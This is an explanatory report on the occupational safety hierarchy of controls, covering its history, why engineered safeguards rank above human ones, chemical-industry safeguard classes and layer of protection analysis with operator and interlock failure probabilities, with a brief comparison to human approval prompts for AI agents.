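# The hierarchy of controls and its preference for engineered over human safeguards

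## What the hierarchy of controls is and where it came from

The hierarchy of controls ranks ways to deal with a hazard. Removing the hazard comes first, barriers and devices that keep it away from people come in the middle, and rules, training and protective gear come last. Safety engineers learn the ranking early, as do industrial hygienists, who limit what workers breathe, touch and hear. Regulators in the United States, Australia and elsewhere have written versions of it into law. The best-known version comes from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls* has five levels, which are elimination, substitution, engineering controls, administrative controls and personal protective equipment. They run from most to least effective in general, and employers are to work down from the top.

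### Five levels in one print shop

In a small print shop that uses solvent-based inks, the solvent evaporates as the ink dries, and the press operators breathe the vapour through the whole shift.

Elimination means removing the hazard itself. The owner might stop printing catalogues and send them to customers as files, so that the shop has no ink, solvent or vapour. NIOSH prefers elimination to every other control because no exposure can occur. It acknowledges that elimination and substitution can be the hardest measures to fit into an existing process, but says they may be the simplest and cheapest while somebody is still designing the process or choosing equipment, such as a new press.

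Substitution means replacing the source of a hazard with something safer. NIOSH gives the example of printing with plant-based inks instead of solvent-based ones. Because the new material can bring its own risks, NIOSH asks employers to compare them with the old risks before switching. *Preventing Illness and Injury in the Workplace* (1985), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, describes how industry replaced petroleum naphtha with carbon tetrachloride, which turned out to be toxic. By 1985, some of the solvents that then replaced carbon tetrachloride, including trichloroethylene, had also come under suspicion.

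An engineering control is a physical or technical change that keeps the hazard away from people without their having to act. The owner could enclose the press, or fit a hood and fan that draw off the vapour where it leaves the ink. The solvent would still be in the building, but little of it would reach anyone's lungs. According to NIOSH, the most effective engineering controls are part of the equipment's original design, block the hazard at its source, prevent users from interfering with them, need very little action from the user and do not make the work harder. A hood that operators have to swing into place before every run needs too much action from them, and if it also hides the sheet they are trying to inspect, it makes their work harder. Operators will probably leave such a hood out of position much of the time.

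The worksheet *Identifying Hazard Control Options* (2025) lists exhaust ventilation as an engineering control, along with guardrails, machine guards and interlocks. An interlock is a device or program that blocks an action unless a stated condition holds. In the print shop, it could keep the press from starting unless the exhaust fan is running. Engineering controls tend to cost more up front than the measures below them but less to operate, especially where one installation protects several workers.

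Administrative controls are procedures, rules, training, sign-offs and supervision, which work only if people carry them out. The owner can rotate staff so that nobody spends a full day at the press, schedule breaks in another room, keep visitors out and teach everyone to close the ink cans. According to NIOSH, these controls are meant to reduce the duration, frequency or intensity of exposure. Unless people remember to close the cans, the vapour is as thick as before, but each operator breathes it for fewer hours.

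Personal protective equipment, which in this shop means respirators and gloves, comes last. NIOSH says it can work, but only when workers use it correctly and consistently. An employer who hands out respirators therefore also needs a programme for selecting, inspecting and replacing them, training the wearers, and checking that the programme still works. Respirators seem cheap compared with a ventilation system, but the cost adds up when many people wear them every day. An employer must still provide them while better controls are being developed, when those controls do not reduce exposure enough, and when nothing else is available.

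An employer may use several levels at once, and a shop with an exhaust hood still needs somebody trained to notice that it has stopped. But the main division in the hierarchy is between the third and fourth levels. NIOSH considers the first three more effective because they control exposures "without significant human interaction", while the last two require continuing effort from workers and their supervisors. In this report, an engineered safeguard, such as the hood, is one that works without a person noticing, deciding or acting at that moment, and a human safeguard, such as the rule about lids, is one that depends on a person doing one of those things.

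### Shorter versions for designers

Lists for designers are shorter because the company that built the press cannot rotate the print shop's staff or check their respirators. Laughery and Wogalter (2020), in *The Safety Hierarchy and Its Role in Safety Decisions*, give the usual form for consumer products, "design, guard and warn". The designer first looks for an alternative design that eliminates or reduces the hazard. If none is feasible, the designer puts a guard between the user and the hazard. Warnings come last.

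Makers of industrial machinery follow much the same sequence, called the three-step method, which is the core of ISO 12100, the international standard on machinery safety. The steps are inherently safe design, then guards and other protective devices, then information for use. On a power press, which stamps metal between two dies, the first step might be to narrow the opening until a finger no longer fits. The second might be a fixed guard, or a light curtain that stops the stroke when a hand breaks the beam, and the third might be a warning plate and a manual. The buyer of the press is responsible for training, supervision and protective gear.

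The US Department of Defense has its own five-step list, the system safety order of precedence in its standard MIL-STD-882. This list also moves from relying on devices to relying on people. A warning device, such as a gas alarm, detects danger by itself but protects nobody until a person reacts.

| NIOSH level | Three-step method (ISO 12100) | Order of precedence (MIL-STD-882) |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Inherently safe design | Eliminate the hazard through design selection |
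| Substitution | Inherently safe design | Reduce the risk through design alteration |
| Engineering controls | Guards and protective devices | Engineered features or devices |
| No separate level | Information for use | Warning devices |
| Administrative controls | Information for use; the rest falls to the employer | Signs, procedures and training |
| Personal protective equipment | Falls to the employer | Same step as signs, procedures and training |

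The rows match only roughly, and specialists disagree about several of them. ANSI/AIHA Z10, a 2005 American standard for safety management systems, has six levels because its drafting committee listed warnings separately, after engineering controls. The Office of Technology Assessment counted substitution as a kind of engineering control. Jensen does the same in *Hierarchies of Hazard Control*, and thinks that the usual list confuses what sort of measure something is with how high it should rank. A substitute chemical may remove nearly all of the danger or hardly any of it, so "substitution" has no fixed rank.

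Jensen's remedy is to keep two lists. The first has three priorities: eliminate the hazard, use engineering controls, and use administrative methods. The second has nine strategies, each belonging to one of the priorities, and the strategies within a priority are not ranked. Protective equipment therefore ranks level with training and warnings. Jensen supports this with the example of a noisy room. Neither a sign on the door nor a box of earplugs that nobody has learned to use will protect anyone's hearing, but the sign, training, conveniently placed earplugs and an enforced rule do a good deal together.

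Even Jensen's scheme keeps the broad order of removing the hazard first, then engineering it away from people, then relying on what people do. The designers' lists and NIOSH's also share this order, which makes it the safest part of the doctrine to reason from. Arguments about whether gloves rank below training do not affect it.

### From mine ventilation to the inverted pyramid

Physicians and engineers knew the individual control measures long before anyone ranked them. The Safety Institute of Australia's *Control* (2012), a chapter in a reference work for safety professionals, traces writing on work-related disease back to ancient Rome. It identifies the first book on controlling industrial hazards as a 1556 work by Georgius Agricola, which discussed the need for ventilation machines in mines, now classed as an engineering control. Bernardino Ramazzini's book on the diseases of workers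 (1700) stressed personal cleanliness and protective clothing, measures at the bottom of the modern hierarchy.

Britain's Factories Act of 1844 obliged mill owners to fence flywheels and other moving parts. *What is a safety 'control'?*, a 2026 systematic review by Raheemy, Sherratt and Hallowell, incorrectly names the Factory and Workshop Act of 1878 as the first statute to require machine guarding. A clear preference for changing the workplace over instructing the worker appears a little later, with Thomas Legge, who became Britain's first medical inspector of factories in the late 1890s and worked mainly on lead poisoning. *The Pump Handle*, a public-health blog, reprinted some of his axioms in 2009. In one, he wrote that until the employer has done everything, "the workman can do next to nothing to protect himself". Another concerns influences "external to the workman".

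American insurers reached a similar view in their work on injuries. Hansen (1914), in *Universal Safety Standards*, compiled rules and drawings for an association of casualty insurance companies, covering guards for practically every type of machine found in machine shops and foundries. Anticipating the complaint that he had neglected the human element, he argued that where a machine is the immediate cause of an accident, guarding it prevents the accident even if a careless workman is standing there. Some of his specifications already guard against the failure of another safeguard. For example, a steam engine must have a governor to control its speed and a valve gear that stops the engine if the governor fails.

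Opinion did not move steadily towards Hansen's view. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich published *Industrial Accident Prevention*, an analysis of about 75,000 accident reports, and concluded that most accidents came from the unsafe acts of careless or reckless individuals. Employers who accepted this tried to change their employees' behaviour. According to the Safety Institute of Australia, safety professionals, regulators and unions objected that blaming the worker does nothing to reduce the risks built into the workplace. This objection led to calls for a move from the "safe person" to the "safe place".

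The best-documented source of the hierarchy is the series of American respirator standards, which the Office of Technology Assessment traced from edition to edition. In 1938 a committee of the American Standards Association set requirements for protective equipment. It did not rank methods of control, but it remarked in the commentary that "it is obviously better to remove the hazard, when this is possible". Its example was granite cutting, where an exhaust system that removes the dust is preferable to a mask that filters it. The 1959 revision moved this preference from the commentary into the standard itself, which made respirators a supplement to other methods and not a replacement for them. By 1969 the "primary objective" was to prevent contamination of the air by engineering "as far as feasible", with respirators used where engineering was not feasible or not yet in place.

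In 1970 Congress passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which created NIOSH and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the agency that writes and enforces the rules. In 1971 OSHA adopted the 1969 paragraph word for word as federal regulation. Its rules on noise and airborne toxic substances, from the same year, were slightly different. They allowed "administrative or engineering" controls as the first resort and left only protective equipment for last. The early federal rules therefore ranked respirators and earplugs last more firmly than they ranked safeguards that rely on people below engineered ones.

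Many popular accounts leave out the respirator standards and give a single date. The Texas Department of Insurance's *Reducing hazards with the Hierarchy of Controls* says that the National Safety Council, a private American safety organisation, introduced the hierarchy in 1950. SAFTENG's *The "Hierarchy of Controls" in the Year 2023* (2023), an article for safety practitioners, says the Council put all five levels in place that year. Neither names a document. The Texas account also wrongly describes NIOSH as the educational branch of OSHA, although the two are separate agencies. The Safety Institute of Australia also credits the Council, but gives the date only as "the 1950's". It adds that the early versions lacked elimination, citing a 1976 list of ten measures that begins with substitution and ends with training.

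The Office of Technology Assessment quotes a ranking from the Council's *Accident Prevention Manual*: eliminate the hazard, enclose or guard it, train personnel, prescribe protective equipment. That list starts with elimination, so either the Australian footnote is wrong or the quotation comes from a later edition. The Online Books Page's *More about National Safety Council*, a catalogue of scanned books, has editions of the manual from 1946, 1951 and 1955, which would be a place to start checking. In any case, the idea is older than 1950, since the 1938 committee had it in print.

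The origin of the five-level form is uncertain too. Commenting on an OSHA review that opened in 1983, NIOSH described three elements: prevent emissions at the source, remove them from the path to the worker, and control them at the worker. By January 2009, NIOSH's website described a hierarchy of controls as the traditional method, with elimination and substitution as the most effective measures. An archived copy of NIOSH's *Engineering Controls* from October 2012 gives all five levels as a plain list, and by December 2016 the agency was drawing them as the upside-down triangle now displayed in workshops. *The Hierarchy of Controls* (2022), an article in the Council's magazine Safety+Health, attributes the definitions of the five levels to NIOSH, not to the Council.

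### What follows from ranking attention below devices

If the owner of the print shop tells an apprentice to check before every run that the exhaust fan is on, that is an administrative control, and it fails when the apprentice is distracted. Replacing the check with an interlock moves the safeguard from the fourth level to the third, but the solvent remains and the interlock can fail. Switching to a solvent-free ink would leave no solvent vapour to control. People tend to describe both changes as engineering the problem out, but the hierarchy ranks removing a hazard first and automating a safeguard in the middle.

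The same two steps are easy to confuse when the safeguard is a person overseeing a computer system. Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person monitors, approves, corrects or stops an AI system's decisions. An AI agent takes actions through software tools as well as answering questions, and oversight of it often takes the form of an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow one action before it runs. A person who reads such a prompt is in the apprentice's position. A program that blocks the action resembles the interlock, and an agent that never receives access to files cannot delete them, even if no one is overseeing it.

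Read literally, the hierarchy puts human oversight near the bottom and recommends replacing it wherever a device will serve. Whether that is good advice depends on why human attention ranks below devices and on how well the ranking holds up in the industries that produced it. Raheemy and colleagues conclude that the ranking rests more on professional consensus than on empirical evidence. The answer also depends on whether the same reasons apply to an automated check on an AI system's decisions, since a fan interlock tests only one condition, which everyone in the shop agrees on.

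## What makes a safeguard engineered, and why it ranks above a human one

Safety texts usually give the reason for the ranking in a sentence. Jensen puts administrative methods last because they "ultimately depend on performance by humans", and safety professionals normally consider people less reliable than engineering. Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, a study of British hospitals, spell out more of the reasoning. Accidents come from exposure to a hazard, so removing the hazard should work best. People are fallible, so a safeguard should leave as little as possible to their behaviour. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

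1. People make errors at a rate that training cannot bring to zero.
2. A safeguard that needs no action at the moment of danger removes those chances to err.
3. A safeguard that acts nearer the source of a hazard protects everyone exposed to it.
4. Devices keep their effect when people's attention fades.

If all four hold, an organisation that can choose between a device and an instruction should choose the device.

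### Testing the premises

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divides unintended errors into two groups. In a slip or lapse, someone presses the wrong button or forgets a step in a familiar task. In a mistake, someone does the wrong thing believing it to be right. An apprentice who has checked the print shop's exhaust fan two hundred times, and forgets once because a customer is talking, has had a lapse. More training would not have helped, because the apprentice knew what to do. According to HSE, slips and lapses are common in well-practised tasks that people can do without concentrating.

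Training does much better against mistakes, and HSE recommends it for them. An essay in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, by a former safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, cites the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island, where training had not prepared the operators for what happened. Liberati and colleagues add that "training" covers everything from a lecture to a simulated emergency with a whole team, so giving all of it a single low rank is misleading. A defender of the hierarchy can accept this, because the premise requires only that training cannot prevent some errors. But the case for a device is then strongest where people repeat a familiar check, and weaker where they do not know what to do.

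Another difficulty with the claim that a device removes chances to err is that people have to design, install and maintain the device, and can do it badly. The Nuclear Engineering International essay describes a leak of radioactive material into the sea from the Sellafield nuclear site in England, which caused an outcry in 1984. After an operating error, unsuitable material reached the tanks that held waste for discharge. The company believed it could pump such material back to the plant. But the return route ran partly through the 10-inch sea pipe before narrowing to a 2-inch line, so the liquid moved through the wide section at about a twenty-fifth of its speed in the narrow one. Solids settled in the wide section and later washed out to sea.

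The essay's reply to this objection is that designers usually have time to check their work and often catch their own slips before the design is complete, while an operator may have only seconds. A device therefore moves the chance of error to an earlier, calmer time, which helps only if somebody uses that time to check. At Sellafield, a hazard and operability study (a structured review of how each part of a plant could go wrong) would have found the pipe problem, but nobody had done one.

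The premise about the source is the easiest to see in practice. 3M, which sells respirators, acknowledges that the other levels of the hierarchy can protect many people at once, while protective equipment protects only its wearer. A hood over the press also protects the cleaner and the courier. However, a safeguard can act near the source and still need human action. Closing the ink cans acts at the source but depends on somebody remembering to do it, while a car's airbag is automatic but acts at the last moment, beside the person. The premise is therefore a reason to prefer the hood to a respirator, but not to prefer a fan interlock to an apprentice who checks the fan, since the interlock and the apprentice protect the same people. A defender could reply that a safeguard at the source has to work all day, which suits a machine better than a person, but that reply depends on the premise about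 attention.

A fan interlock doesn't tire towards the end of a shift as a worker does, but devices deteriorate too, and a standby device can do so unnoticed for months. *Procedural, Active, and Passive Safety*, a book chapter on the chemical industry, describes four emergency power units, three in hospitals and one in a chemical plant, that failed to start when needed. It also covers the blowout preventer that should have sealed the well in the Gulf of Mexico oil disaster.

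Engineers can test a device on a schedule, replace it when it fails, and estimate its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when needed. A person's attention is harder to test, because a careful check on Monday morning is weak evidence that the same person will be careful on Thursday night. But testing a device is itself an administrative control, so the case for ranking engineered safeguards above human ones holds for devices that people maintain. An interlock that nobody has tested since its installation may be no better than an inattentive worker.

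### The rival reading: who carries the burden

NIOSH says it bases the order of the controls on "general effectiveness". It also argued from effectiveness in its comments on OSHA's 1989 proposal on controls and respirators, saying the central issue was how effective engineering controls are compared with respirators.

Other writers explain the order by who has to do the work. eCampusOntario's *Hazard Control*, a chapter in an open textbook, argues that protective equipment "places the burden of implementation on the worker", who may also come under pressure not to wear it. J. J. Keller (2025), a publisher of compliance guides, notes that respirators are uncomfortable in hot weather, make breathing harder, and add to the strain with their weight. On this reading, the hierarchy is a rule about fairness, because the employer created the hazard and should deal with it before asking workers to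 compensate for it.

A rule of that kind would not need evidence that one measure reduces more harm than another. Keating's *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?* (2018) disputes the view that American regulators must always weigh costs against benefits, and defends standards that require safety or feasible precautions instead. Someone who ranks controls by burden could argue similarly.

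If the burden reading is right, a trial showing that well-fitted respirators and a hood reduce exposure equally would not change the order, because workers wearing respirators would still have to breathe through filters all day. The reading also changes the rank of some human safeguards. When an employer pays a supervisor to double-check a dangerous batch, the checking puts no burden on the endangered worker, so being a person is no longer a reason to rank the supervisor below an interlock. An interlock that slows the operator down might even rank below the supervisor.

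The burden reading explains well why respirators and gloves come last, but not why engineers prefer a strong wall to an automatic shutdown system, since the employer pays for both. Engineers prefer the wall because less has to work when something goes wrong. The chemical industry sorts its safeguards on the same basis.

### Inherent, passive, active and procedural safeguards

Hendershot, an engineer at the chemical company Rohm and Haas, divides safeguards into four groups in *Inherently Safer Design* (2004) and illustrates them with ways of cutting grass.

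| Group | Example | What has to work when a foot comes near the blade |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Use a string trimmer instead of a rotary mower | Nothing, because there is no blade |
| Passive | Cover the blade with the mower's deck | Nothing has to move, but the deck must be intact |
| Active | Fit a "dead man" switch that disengages the blade when the operator lets go of the handle | The switch and the mechanism it controls |
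| Procedural | Train the operator to wear steel-toed shoes and safety glasses | The operator must already have put the shoes on |

NIOSH's engineering level includes both passive and active safeguards. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* (1994, as since amended) define passive measures as design features that work "without human, mechanical, or other energy input". Active measures use such input to detect a problem and respond to it. Hendershot's example of a passive safeguard is a vessel built to withstand 200 pounds per square inch, holding a reaction that can reach at most 120. The vessel can contain a runaway reaction without a sensor detecting the pressure or a valve opening.

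Hendershot says that inherent safeguards are "usually (but not always)" the most reliable and procedural ones the least. According to the consultancy Primatech, the amended US rules require plant owners to consider measures in order from inherent to procedural.

### Removing a hazard and automating a safeguard

Hendershot uses "hazard" to mean a property of a material or of the conditions of its use, such as the toxicity of chlorine or the energy in compressed air. Eliminating a hazard therefore requires changing the material or the conditions. An automatic trip, which shuts equipment down when a measurement passes a limit, changes neither. Like the print shop's fan interlock, it leaves the hazard in place and can fail.

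A trip can also operate too late to prevent the accident. A bulletin from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, describes an interlock on a small chemical tank that was supposed to stop the feed pump and close a valve before the tank could overflow (CCPS, 2008). When the level control malfunctioned, the high-level switch tripped, but the tank overflowed before the valve closed and the pump stopped. Nobody was hurt. CCPS advises plants to test the whole system, and to ask in safety reviews whether anyone has verified that an automatic shut-off works. AIChE's *People Are a Critical Part of Safe Operations* (2023) describes a review team at a flammable liquids store that asked where the last high-level alarm was set. The engineer admitted that it was at 99% of the tank's height, which left almost no room for any response.

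A firm can still have good reason to add a trip. Chemical Processing's *Rethink your approach to process safety* credits layers of protective features with a significant improvement in the chemical industry's safety record, but points out that this approach starts by accepting the hazard rather than removing it. Hendershot describes a different approach at a European manufacturer that used to store many tonnes of phosgene, a poisonous gas, between two stages of production. It switched to a process that makes phosgene only when the next stage needs it, without storing any, so far less gas could escape even if every valve and alarm failed.

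Changing a material can introduce a new hazard, as it did with the replacements for naphtha, and so can adding a device. In Hendershot's account, early airbags sometimes seriously injured or killed small people, mostly women and children, in crashes too mild to have hurt them badly otherwise. One response was to advise that children sit in the back, a procedural measure. Another was to let owners disarm the airbag, which Hendershot classes as inherent because it eliminated the airbag's hazard, although it left people less protected in a serious crash. An inherently safer design is therefore safer only with respect to a particular hazard, and designers have to check the others separately.

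### Hard cases

The US chemical accident rules list alarms as active measures, alongside automatic shutdown systems, although a person still has to respond to an alarm. In a tank overflow described in a report on MIT OpenCourseWare, a high-level alarm sounded in the control room at 09:37 and the operator acknowledged it. About a minute and a half later someone disabled it, and at 09:50 the tank appears to have overflowed. The detector worked, but nothing stopped the liquid. If the test is whether someone has to notice, decide or act at the moment of danger, an alarm is a human safeguard with an engineered detector. HSE's list of common errors in risk assessment includes assuming that an operator will always be present, spot the problem and act at once.

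An interlock with a bypass key is harder to classify. Suppose the print shop's fan interlock has a key that lets a mechanic run the press with the fan off during repairs. While the key is in a locked drawer, the interlock is an engineered safeguard. If somebody leaves the key in the switch because the fan trips too often, the press can run without the fan, and the only protection left is a rule about keys. HSE finds that people who work around a safeguard are rarely malicious. They usually want to get the job done, often with badly designed or maintained equipment. Removing the key is not obviously better, because a mechanic may have to run the press in conditions the designer never considered. The Nuclear Engineering International essay points out that when a rule is wrong, breaking it can prevent an accident.

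One of the hospitals that Liberati and colleagues studied introduced prescribing software that would not release a prescription until a pharmacist had checked it. They classed this as an engineering control because it forces the check to happen. At another hospital, a ward pharmacist compared patients' medication records and talked staff through any errors, which they classed as an administrative control. Both measures depend on a pharmacist's judgement. The software prevents staff from forgetting the check, but it cannot prevent a careless check or the approval of a wrong dose. Unlike a fan interlock, which tests whether air is moving, it tests only whether a person has responded. Two of the researchers independently classified all 42 of the hospitals' measures, agreed on 36 (85.7%), and settled the other six by discussion.

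A second person's sign-off usually counts as a procedural safeguard. Chemical Processing gives the example of a supervisor who independently reweighs a critical catalyst before the operator adds it to a reactor. The second weighing would catch an operator's misreading of the scale, but not an error in the recipe they both follow or a fault in a scale they both use. A supervisor who only signs the operator's sheet may miss the misreading too. The plant could also install a valve that stays shut until two recorded weights match, which would automate the comparison, but people would still do the weighing.

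Specialists classify lockout/tagout differently. In this procedure, a worker cuts off a machine's energy supply before repairing it, then locks the switch and hangs a tag on it. The North Carolina Department of Labor's *What is meant by hierarchy of controls?* lists this as an administrative control, while Jensen puts it among the engineering strategies. Both classifications are accurate, because the lock holds without anyone's attention but only protects people once a worker has fitted it.

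### What counts as a control

Raheemy and colleagues found no agreed definition of a safety control, but they found four recurring features. The control is chosen deliberately for a particular hazard, acts directly on the hazardous energy, can be verified as present and working, and remains effective when people make errors. They illustrate the disagreement with the permit-to-work, a written authorisation for a dangerous job. It is an administrative barrier in one classification, a lower-tier safeguard in another and a soft defence in a third, while schemes that list only critical controls leave it out.

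The most precise definition in their review is of a "direct control", which Hallowell, one of the reviewers, published in 2023 for preventing deaths and serious injuries. A direct control must be aimed at a high-energy hazard, which in this research means one with more than about 1,500 joules, roughly the energy an 80-kilogram worker gains in a two-metre fall. It must reduce exposure so far that nobody should reasonably expect a serious injury if workers install, verify and use it properly. It must also keep working when someone makes an unintentional error unrelated to installing or operating it.

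Lockout/tagout passes this test, but a permit-to-work does not. Seat belts also pass, although Hendershot lists wearing them as a procedural measure. A safeguard can therefore pass if it needs human action beforehand, such as a driver fastening the belt or a mechanic fitting the lock, but not if it needs someone to act correctly during the accident. The test applies only to physical energy, so it cannot classify the pharmacist's software.

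The condition about proper installation and use makes devices look better than they are. An alarm set at 99% of a tank's height and a key left in an interlock are both failures of installation or use, so this definition does not count them against the device. It makes no such allowance for the supervisor who weighs the catalyst again, although that check is also reliable when done properly. A fair comparison would count bad settings, missed tests and bypasses against the device, just as it counts lapses of attention against the supervisor.

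## How process safety puts numbers on operators and interlocks

Chemical engineers have used numbers to compare operators with devices since the 1990s. In layer of protection analysis (LOPA), an engineer estimates how often an accident would happen with the safeguards a plant already has, then works out how reliable any further safeguard must be. Several chemical companies developed the method separately, and CCPS published the textbook in 2001. *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) estimates that engineers have probably carried out several million of these analyses. Bridges and Dowell were the textbook's principal authors, and much of the paper lists complaints about how companies use the method.

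The hierarchy of controls ranks interlocks above operators but doesn't quantify the difference. An engineer using layer of protection analysis (LOPA) has to assign each a probability of failure on demand.

### A worked example: the overfilled tank

A storage tank has an automatic level control that closes the feed valve when the tank is full. If the control fails, a high-level alarm should bring an operator to shut off the feed by hand, and a containment wall should hold anything that spills. The company is deciding whether to add an automatic trip with its own sensor and valve. An engineer analyzes the decision in six steps.

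1. Choose one cause and one consequence. Here the level control fails and liquid escapes past the wall. Other causes, such as a delivery into the wrong tank, need their own analysis.
2. Estimate how often the cause, called the initiating event, occurs. This control fails 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years.
3. Set a tolerable frequency for the consequence. This company accepts 2 spills per million years.
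4. List the protection layers and give each a probability of failure on demand. The wall fails 1 time in 100 and the operator 1 time in 10.
5. Multiply. The result is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 spills a year, or 100 per million years.
6. Divide the tolerable frequency by that result. Since 2 ÷ 100 = 0.02, the trip may fail at most 2 times in 100.

If the company gives the operator no credit, the estimated spill frequency without the trip is 0.1 × 0.01 per year, or 1,000 spills per million years, and the trip may fail no more than 0.002 of the time. Crediting the operator therefore lets the company use a trip that fails ten times as often.

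Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities is valid only if the layers are independent. For example, the wall must be no more likely to leak when the operator has missed the alarm. Each layer must also be able to stop the accident on its own, and the plant must maintain it and have evidence for its failure probability.

Standards for automatic trips sort them by the same probability. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511, its version for process plants. India adopted the first edition of IEC 61511 unchanged, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2003) defines the safety integrity levels (SILs).

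| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which the trip reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |

There is also a fourth level, but under the standard plants should avoid it where they reasonably can, because its performance is so hard to achieve and maintain. An engineer who finds that a function needs level 4 should consider an inherently safer process or more layers of protection. Each level applies to a whole function, from the sensor through the logic to the valve, so a good sensor alone is not enough to reach one. For the tank, a trip that can be allowed to fail 0.02 of the time needs level 1, and one that can be allowed to fail only 0.002 of the time needs level 2.

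### The credit for answering an alarm

The 0.1 figure for the operator is customary. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/IEC 61511-2* (2003), the guidance volume to the same standard, lets a plant claim that an alarm and an operator reduce risk by a factor of up to 10 without designing them to IEC 61511. The plant must document the response, show that the operator has time for it, and ensure the operator will be trained. To claim a larger factor, it must design the whole chain to the standard, including the sensor, the alarm, the operator's response and the equipment the operator uses. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* sets the same limit.

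Bridges and Clark (2011), in *LOPA and Human Reliability*, give more detail on these conditions. The operator has to detect the problem, diagnose it, choose an action and complete it while the accident can still be stopped. Somebody must check the action in the field, since some manual valves take several operators more than an hour to close. The plant should have a written trouble-shooting guide, and if it relies on drills as evidence, each operator should practise the response about once a year. The alarm also has to stand out. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection*, a conference paper, lists nuisance alarms and alarm floods, in which many alarms sound at once, among the problems that affect an operator's response.

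The time left before the tank overflows depends on where the engineer sets the alarm. If the tank holds 200 cubic metres and fills at 60 cubic metres an hour, an alarm at 90% of capacity leaves 20 minutes. An alarm at 99%, like the one AIChE's review team found, would leave two minutes.

Nuclear regulators give operators even less credit. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects safety systems to work for about 30 minutes before anyone has to intervene (*Early initiation of safety systems*, 2024). European regulators have a similar rule for reactors, and the International Atomic Energy Agency suggests minimum times of 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant. When analysing the accidents a reactor must be designed to withstand, a designer normally gives no credit for operator action in those first minutes, however well trained the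 operator is. In LOPA, this means a probability of failure on demand of 1. Under such a rule, the tank's operator, with 20 minutes to act, would earn no credit, and the trip would have to reach level 2.

The 30 minutes is a design principle, meant to make designers provide large enough automatic systems. ONR acknowledges that it does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. ONR bases the principle on the premise that errors are most likely just after an accident begins, when the operator faces many alarms and does not yet understand the situation. Plants with simpler faults may argue for less time. ONR's example is a crane driver, who is already in control of the load and only ever has to stop the crane.

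The rule restricts what a designer may rely on, but operators may still start a safety system before it starts automatically or try to restore one that has failed. They should not be able to switch off a system that is responding correctly to a danger signal.

### When the alarm and the control share a sensor

To save money, the company might connect the alarm to the sensor that the level control already uses. If that sensor sticks at 80%, the tank appears to have room, so the control keeps filling it and the alarm stays silent. For this failure, the alarm's probability of failure on demand is 1, however attentive the operator is.

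The control can also fail because of its valve or controller, so suppose the sensor causes 4 failures in 10. Then 0.04 failures a year always get past the alarm, and the other 0.06 get past it 1 time in 10, for a total of 0.046 a year. With an independent sensor, the total would be 0.01. The alarm now reduces the risk by a factor of about 2 instead of 10, so the trip needs level 2 again. With these figures, a level 1 trip would be enough only if the sensor caused fewer than about one in nine of the control's failures.

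| Alarm and operator | Spills per million years without a trip | Highest acceptable failure probability for the trip | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, credited at 0.1 | 100 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Shared sensor, causing 4 control failures in 10 | 460 | 0.004 | 2 |
| No credit | 1,000 | 0.002 | 2 |

An engineer following LOPA's rules would use the bottom row. Bridges and colleagues say LOPA cannot be used where layers depend on each other, so a company that wants partial credit needs a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to an accident. The IEC guidance also rules out counting an alarm that shares a sensor with a control whose failure would cause the accident.

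Sharing the sensor with the trip as well would be worse. The 0.04 sensor failures a year would then disable the control, the alarm and the trip together, leaving only the wall. The company could expect 400 spills per million years however reliable the rest of the trip was. IEC 61511 forbids this kind of sharing unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable.

A stuck sensor that disables two or three safeguards is a common-cause failure. Installing a second copy of a safeguard does not protect against such failures, as an example in the Bureau of Indian Standards guidance shows. A system with duplicated parts fails about 3 times in 10,000 demands, so it reduces the risk by a factor of about 3,300. Multiplying the factors for two such systems gives a reduction of more than 10 million. The guidance calls that result incorrect because the two systems may share a technology,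 a specification, a programmer or a maintenance crew, or be hit by the same lightning strike. If 1% of the first system's failures came from a cause that also disabled the second, the two would fail together about 3 times in a million demands, over 30 times as often as the multiplication predicts. The guidance suggests making the second system simpler and as different from the first as possible.

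People can also fail together. Bridges and Clark normally give no credit to anyone in the same work group as the operator whose mistake causes the overfill, including the supervisor, because colleagues soon come to trust each other. Maintenance and operations staff usually count as one group for the same reason. A group of checkers counts as a separate safeguard only if it shares no staff with the group it checks and has an incentive to find and report mistakes. Bridges and Clark normally make an exception when distance, time or a repeated alarm separates the second chance from the first.

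Independence is difficult to show even for one operator. The Health and Safety Laboratory (2016), HSE's research arm, pointed out that operators both control the process and act as a safeguard when it goes wrong. If the tank's operator misunderstands which valves are open, the same mistake can cause the overfill and lead to the wrong response to the alarm.

### Where the operator's figure comes from

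Bridges and Clark put the probability that an operator misses or mishandles an alarm at about 0.05 under the best conditions, which analysts normally round up to 0.1. They cite a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission method in giving factors by which poor conditions can multiply error rates: up to 20 for fatigue, 10 for workload and 50 for problems such as illness or alcohol. Twenty times 0.05 is 1, so an exhausted operator may be no safeguard at all. The customary 0.1 therefore applies to an alert, well-trained operator in a well-run control room.

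The factor of 10 is also a convention of the standard. IEC 61511 limits the credit for an ordinary control system used as a protection layer to just below the same factor, so a trained operator and an uncertified electronic control loop get about the same credit. The limit marks how much a plant may claim before it has to follow the full standard, so it is not evidence that people fail ten times as often as machines. HSE's guidance for inspectors gives no reliability figure for operators and warns that the techniques for estimating one need expert users and are open to user error.

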